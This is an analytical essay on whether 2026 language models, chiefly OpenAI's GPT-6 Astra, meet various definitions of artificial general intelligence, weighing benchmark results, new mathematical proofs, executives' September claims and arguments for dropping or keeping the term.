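AlphaStar, a 2019 program that learned one game from random weights, is a poor guide to language models in 2026. Models have since learned to translate a rare language from a grammar book and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than typical successful players, both from a small amount of new information in their context.

Present systems still learn poorly in that they need a lot of data in training and retain little afterwards. It is much less clear that they are poor at using new information in front of them, which is the ability closest to Bouchard's phrase about learning quickly from very little new data.

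Bouchard considers most benchmarks almost worthless as evidence about AGI, with the possible exception of the ARC-AGI tests. Even by that standard, the rise in ARC-AGI scores during 2026 should carry some weight, though not necessarily much, because passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, another post on the same forum, makes this point with hangman, a game that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't play.

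### Whether models have had a new idea

Bouchard argued in November 2025 that language models generalise poorly, asking why their trillions of tokens of output did not include a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. If no such idea had existed, that would have been striking evidence that models can do little beyond what their training data covers.

It was doubtful even then, because in December 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind had reported in *Nature* on FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves short programs while a separate program checks the results. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three of them in a line, which anyone with a computer can check. The largest set mathematicians had found contained 496. Bouchard could say that the credit belongs to the whole system, or that one good idea among an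 enormous number of failed attempts is hardly a sign of efficient thinking. Both replies are fair, but with either one he would concede that the model contributed to something new.

Results from 2026 are harder to dismiss. In January, the mathematician Terence Tao described how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had solved problem 728 on a list posed by Paul Erdős, more or less on their own after some feedback on an earlier attempt. They produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As far as Tao and others could tell, the result was not already in the literature. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain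 errors.

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question and that nobody had proved it before. The Erdős problem, which outside mathematicians examined in some detail, is therefore better evidence than a large batch of new manuscripts, because one carefully checked example is enough to refute a claim that there are none.

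Evidence from outside mathematics is usually weaker. A commenter on Bouchard's post, who has a doctorate in philosophy, reported that Anthropic's Claude had raised a clever objection to an idea for a paper. The commenter had never thought of the objection and was fairly sure nobody had published it. The objection may well be new, but that claim rests on one person's memory of the literature.

The new proofs count against Bouchard's claim about ideas, and they also show that a model's fixed methods can reach beyond its stored answers, much as the calculator's do. The model's weights were frozen, and what it proved was not in its training data. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because its rules stay the same, plenty of it is written down, and a computer can check the answers. A model that finds new proofs might still be hopeless at a job in which the customers, suppliers and rules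 keep changing.

### What survives of the argument

Bouchard's definition of general intelligence is still a reasonable choice, though others are in use. The claim that no fixed stock is enough holds for stored answers, and for jobs that depend on facts nobody could have known in advance. No training data from 2025 could include which supplier will let the roofing firm down in 2027. The claim is doubtful for subjects that stay the same, like much of mathematics.

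The word "only" in the third step is too strong. A system can also handle a new task by applying a general method it already has, by practising in a simulation, or by waiting for its developer to retrain it. It must learn quickly from little data when all of these fail because the task is new, the examples are few and the answer is needed soon. People meet such tasks often enough that a system unable to handle them is not general in Bouchard's sense.

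We have to test present systems on those tasks to find out whether they fall short in this way, and "they learn poorly" is too vague to settle the question. A model may learn enough within its context to finish an unfamiliar job, then need the same lessons again the next day. That limitation may disqualify it from some jobs, but we can learn very little about it from AlphaStar's years of practice.

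## Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, had both suggested that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition, but enough of Astra's results are public to assess it against definitions others have proposed.

### What people claimed in September 2026

Greg Brockman's claims about AGI varied in strength. At the launch briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the press report that Siegler quotes. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) takes its headline from his closing words.

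In an interview he went further, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). But in another post he left open whether the era had begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI. Information Age reports that Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while also saying that it was "sort of" here.

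Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on Sunday 6 September, crediting Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had trained it on. In an earlier version of the post, since deleted, he gave the figure as 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). He also promised 400,000 more chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

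Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, a claim Kahn (2026) examines in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* If Huang was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra. His test in March was whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion, and according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". His first reaction to the model itself, quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI* on a physics forum, was that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. But by his count it met only one or two of ten criteria for AGI. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, although its president, Greg Kamradt, praised it in OpenAI's announcement as the best model the foundation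 had tested.

In early October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That describes the ARC-AGI-3 result poorly, because the higher score reported by ARC Prize came from settings that gave Astra a better memory, not better instructions.

### The verdict under each definition

The AGI Society compared Astra's results against tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and many of the proposed tests have no result for Astra. For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, it entered "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must originate something that its designers can't account for by its design.

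Some of the most impressive recent results also came from other models. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The 722 mathematics manuscripts of October also came from an unreleased model. These results are reasons to expect more from OpenAI's next release, but they don't count when judging whether Astra is AGI.

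Except for the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the Astra results in the table are OpenAI's own.

| Definition | Evidence available | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Level 1, "Emerging AGI" | Strong results in coding, mathematics, office software and unfamiliar games | Yes | Very little; ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
| DeepMind Level 2, "Competent AGI" | The same results | Undecided | A task list, a pass mark and scores for skilled adults |
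| Ngo's t-AGI | Scores on separate benchmarks | Undecided | A fair sample of cognitive tasks, with experts working to a time limit |
| Ten-ability profile, 100 per cent required | Published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 only | Undecided, probably no | A profile of Astra, especially its long-term memory storage |
| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3 on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4 on AutomationBench | No, counting jobs or wages | Physical work, and trials against paid workers |
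| OpenAI's other definition: "generally smarter than humans" | The same results | Undecided | Which humans, and smarter at what |
| Researcher surveys: every task, better and more cheaply | About $342 for each ARC-AGI-3 game, against about $18 for a person | No | Lower costs, and success at everything else |
| METR: most non-physical work at expert level | The office and computer-use scores above | Undecided, probably no | Projects lasting months, judged against experts |
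| The reported $100 billion profit threshold | None that an outsider could check | Undecided | A way to measure the "ability" to earn; the contract clause has also ended |
| Yudkowsky: can learn domains unknown when it was switched on | Private ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes for small games, otherwise undecided | Learning a whole trade or science |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently as a human | 99.9 or 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Undecided | Other kinds of skill, and an allowance for earlier training |
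| Bouchard: competence across an open and changing range | The same games | Undecided | Months of work in which the tasks keep changing |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Marcus's own count of one or two | No | At least six more tasks, and a neutral judge |
| Wozniak's coffee test | None | Not tested | A robot body and a stranger's kitchen |
| Legg and Hutter, Wang, and Nilsson | Astra adapts to new games and does some office tasks | None possible | A threshold, which none of these definitions sets |

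Astra does not meet the Charter's definition of AGI, though its benchmark scores alone don't establish this. OSWorld measures how well a model operates a computer, Agents' Last Exam uses realistic office tasks, and AutomationBench tests workflows with several steps. None of the published scores compares Astra with people who do such work for a living, so they can't show whether it outperforms them. But Astra works through a computer, and jobs that people can do entirely from home make up less than half of the American total, by number or by wages. Even perfect scores on all three tests would therefore not show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as the Charter requires.

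Astra comes closer than GPT-5.6 Sol to meeting the other part of the Charter's definition, "highly autonomous". It took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol, and scored seven points higher. OpenAI also says Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions from context and asks a question when a missing detail could change the outcome. A good assistant does the same, but this isn't evidence that Astra could run an accounts department for a month.

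The "probably no" for the ability profile is an inference from how such models work, which assessors could check by running the test. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because each session started afresh. If Astra's weights also stay the same between sessions, it should fail those questions too, unless the assessors give it credit for notes. Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent doesn't settle the question, because the memory it used there lasts only until the game ends.

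### Why the same evidence gives three answers

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a definition says "every", "most" or "a wide range". A system fails a definition that requires "every" task if there is one task it can't do. The cost of playing ARC-AGI-3 is therefore enough for a "no" under the surveys' standard, whatever Astra achieves in mathematics. Level 1 requires only that a system match an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, so a collection of good results is enough for a "yes", despite a few embarrassing failures. A definition that says "most" gives no clear answer until people agree on what to count.

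Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he is confident that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but an example would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in the same article that she does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason better supports leaving the question undecided, since nobody can show that Astra fails to meet a standard that doesn't exist.

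People can also agree on the wording of a definition but disagree about how much of the standard a system must meet. Aguilera Briones examines the phrase "a well-educated adult", which supporters of an arrival claim use when they say that a system outperforms such a person at many tasks. The ten-ability profile uses the same adult as its standard but requires a match on all ten abilities. A system that beats the adult at nine of them but remembers nothing overnight would pass the first test and fail the second. Aguilera Briones argues that the arrival claim is persuasive because it names a demanding standard but requires a system to meet only part of it. He wrote the claim himself as a composite of arguments in circulation, so his criticism isn't aimed at any particular person.

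Whether Astra counts as AGI also depends on what is considered part of the system. Its two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from one model with different memory arrangements. In another set-up, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who played the games had no such tools. An employer would want to know what Astra can do with its tools, but a psychologist comparing its abilities with a person's would have reason to take the tools away or give them to the person too.

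More testing would settle some of the undecided rows. For example, assessors could draw up an ability profile of Astra, or put it to work at a firm for six months. But testing cannot determine how many tasks a "Competent" system has to pass, because somebody has to choose that number.

### Who makes that choice, and what they gain

Aguilera Briones examines who wrote each definition, who can certify that a system meets it, who may revise it, and what interests depend on the result. The table summarizes his findings.

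| Definition | Author | Who certifies | Who may revise it | The author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Nobody in particular | OpenAI, with no published procedure | Declaring AGI helps to raise money; deferring it can reduce regulation |
| DeepMind levels | Google DeepMind researchers | Nobody beyond the researchers' own ratings | The researchers, with no published procedure | Wide use of the scale, and how it rates particular systems |
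| Ten-ability profile | 33 researchers, some linked to AI laboratories or safety groups | The researchers, with their own tests | They control the AI version but not the psychological theory behind it | Wide use of the definition, and support for views they have published |
| Skill acquisition | Chollet and ARC Prize | A public contest with set rules | ARC Prize, which numbers and explains each version | Wide use of the tests and the prize |
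| Researcher surveys | Academic researchers | Nobody; the surveys only forecast | The researchers, between surveys | Professional reputation |

A definition of AGI can be correct even if it benefits the company that wrote it, and Aguilera Briones warns against assuming that the company chose it for that benefit. The risk of bias is greatest when one party writes the standard, decides whether its own product meets it, and can change it afterwards. OpenAI held nearly all of that power under its 2019 contract with Microsoft.

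The September statements are harder to check because Brockman and Huang offered no standard. Their interests are clear. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh remarked that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and he did, since he sells the chips. Critics have interests too. Marcus has spent years arguing that language models fall short, and ARC Prize would have less to do if it declared the gap it measures closed. But ARC Prize published the 99.9 per cent score and praised the model, which is some evidence that its interest did not determine its verdict.

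Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether a second person would reach the same results. He recommends that governments build the capacity to challenge definitions written abroad, and he discloses that he would benefit professionally if they took up his programme.

His verdicts also concern the systems of 2024 and 2025, so they can't be applied to Astra without checking whether the evidence still holds. He found that skill-acquisition definitions did not support a claim that AGI had arrived, partly because the best entry in the 2025 contest had solved only 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Astra's results remove that reason, but they don't establish that Astra is AGI under those definitions.

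### The AI effect and legitimate revision

People who doubt that Astra is AGI are often accused of moving the goalposts. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an "odd paradox", in which each success becomes part of another field and AI researchers are left with only the unsolved problems. A popular version, known as Tesler's theorem, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Reading printed text and recognising speech were once AI research problems, but most people now consider them ordinary software.

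Some of this is prejudice, but some of it is learning from evidence. Before 1997 it was reasonable to suspect that beating the world chess champion required broad intelligence. Then Deep Blue beat him, though it couldn't hold a conversation or play draughts. People who lowered their opinion of chess as a test had evidence for doing so, because a machine had passed the test and plainly lacked the ability they had hoped it measured.

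By contrast, an imaginary critic says in August that a real AGI would learn new games in as few moves as people do. In September, after Astra does so, the critic says that games don't count because the machine was only calculating. But the critic already knew in August that every computer program calculates. The objection would exclude any machine, whatever it did, so it can't be a response to Astra's result.

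The timing of a revision therefore matters. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra came close to a perfect score six months later. ARC Prize's next test will be harder, but the old score still stands under the old rules, and anyone can see what changed. This makes the revision open, even if it frustrates a company that has just passed.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of helping to write the ten-ability definition and then shifting the debate to a harder list. But Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up that list at the end of 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, and the ten-ability definition did not appear until October 2025. So Marcus did not invent a new standard after seeing Astra's results. He did choose the standard less favourable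 to Astra, but Astra had no result under the ten-ability definition for him to cite.

Forrester's complaint that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI is fair. Some are modest, such as learning the basics of a new video game within hours or converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and Astra has at least come close to both. But three others are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system needs eight out of ten, so even one that managed the other seven would have to do one of these, which almost no human could. Failing to do so wouldn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

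People can also lower the standard for AGI. Later definitions, for example, dropped the physical tasks on Minsky's 1970 list. Huang announced AGI twice in six months on different grounds. The same questions apply whether someone lowers a standard or raises it: did they state it before seeing the result, and do they have a reason for the change besides the result?

### The case for dropping the term

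Some researchers think these arguments show that the term isn't worth saving. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that it rests on a mistake about people. They say that humans aren't general at all, because evolution specialised us for the tasks that kept our ancestors alive, and that we fail to notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program beats him easily.

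Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees the first two symbols of a three-symbol sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so every rule for predicting the third symbol is right in exactly four cases out of eight. They conclude that no system can be good at literally everything.

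That conclusion is correct, but it counts against very few definitions of AGI. The theorem weights all sequences equally, including those with no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, and most other definitions cover only things that people do. Goldfeder and colleagues call the DeepMind levels "not feasible" with finite resources, but humanity already performs all of those tasks with the finite resources of several billion brains.

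Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that our time and memory are limited, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply is a good objection to Hassabis's claim about the brain, but it doesn't show that people misuse the word "general". A general hospital doesn't treat everything, but it is general compared with an eye clinic, just as people are general compared with a chess program.

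Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They consider this better than definitions based on performance, which require an ever-growing list of tests.

This definition brings back most of the old difficulties. Somebody has to choose which new tasks to measure speed on, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. "Any task humans can do" is also a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI set. Speed is ambiguous too, since AlphaStar learned in little calendar time but needed an extremely large number of games. Astra's low move counts on ARC-AGI-3 don't include how long it spent thinking, so whether it is AGI would be undecided under this definition too.

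The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American, saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. The flexibility that helps young children learn quickly also makes them poor at planning far ahead. If such trade-offs are unavoidable, no mind can be the best at everything, but few definitions of AGI require more than being fairly good at a great many things, as most adults are. Gopnik's argument is strongest against measuring intelligence with a single score, because a child and a good planner might get the same score despite having different abilities.

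*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* makes a more practical argument that doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. It argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who use it assume they share a goal. It also warns of "generality debt", which developers build up when they use a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends pursuing several specific goals instead. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, adds in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that constant claims of imminent AGI can obscure what AI is already doing to society. The September headlines support his point, since a reader who saw only "AGI has arrived" didn't learn which jobs Astra can do, or that OpenAI was restricting its hacking abilities to a small group of users.

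### The case for keeping it

The simplest reason to keep the term "AGI" is that it marks a real difference in breadth. A chess program can do one thing, while Astra can fill in a tax return, lay out a circuit board and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. People need a word for that breadth, and they were using "AGI" before anyone agreed on how much breadth is enough. The word "adult" is useful in the same way, even though countries set different ages for voting, drinking and marriage.

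The academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a bolder case in *Nature* in February 2026, in "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They argue that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every subject, since no human has either. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a machine for failing a test that most people would also fail. It is less persuasive about learning over time. Nearly everyone can remember next week what they learned today, so a machine that can't do this lacks an ordinary human ability, not a specialist skill like drafting a patent.

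If Chen and his colleagues are right, though, AGI arrived before Astra. They were writing about systems that existed seven months before Astra's release, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said much the same about the models of 2023. On either view, Brockman and Huang were right that AGI is here but wrong about when it came.

Without the term "AGI", lawmakers would still have to say which systems a rule covers, and forecasters would still need to know what would prove them right. Aguilera Briones points out that these purposes call for different definitions. Someone who wants an early warning of danger should accept some false alarms, so a low threshold that Astra already meets may suit them. A court deciding whether a company has lost its rights needs a threshold that two honest assessors would apply in the same way. On the present evidence, they could not do that for most of the definitions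 Astra might meet.
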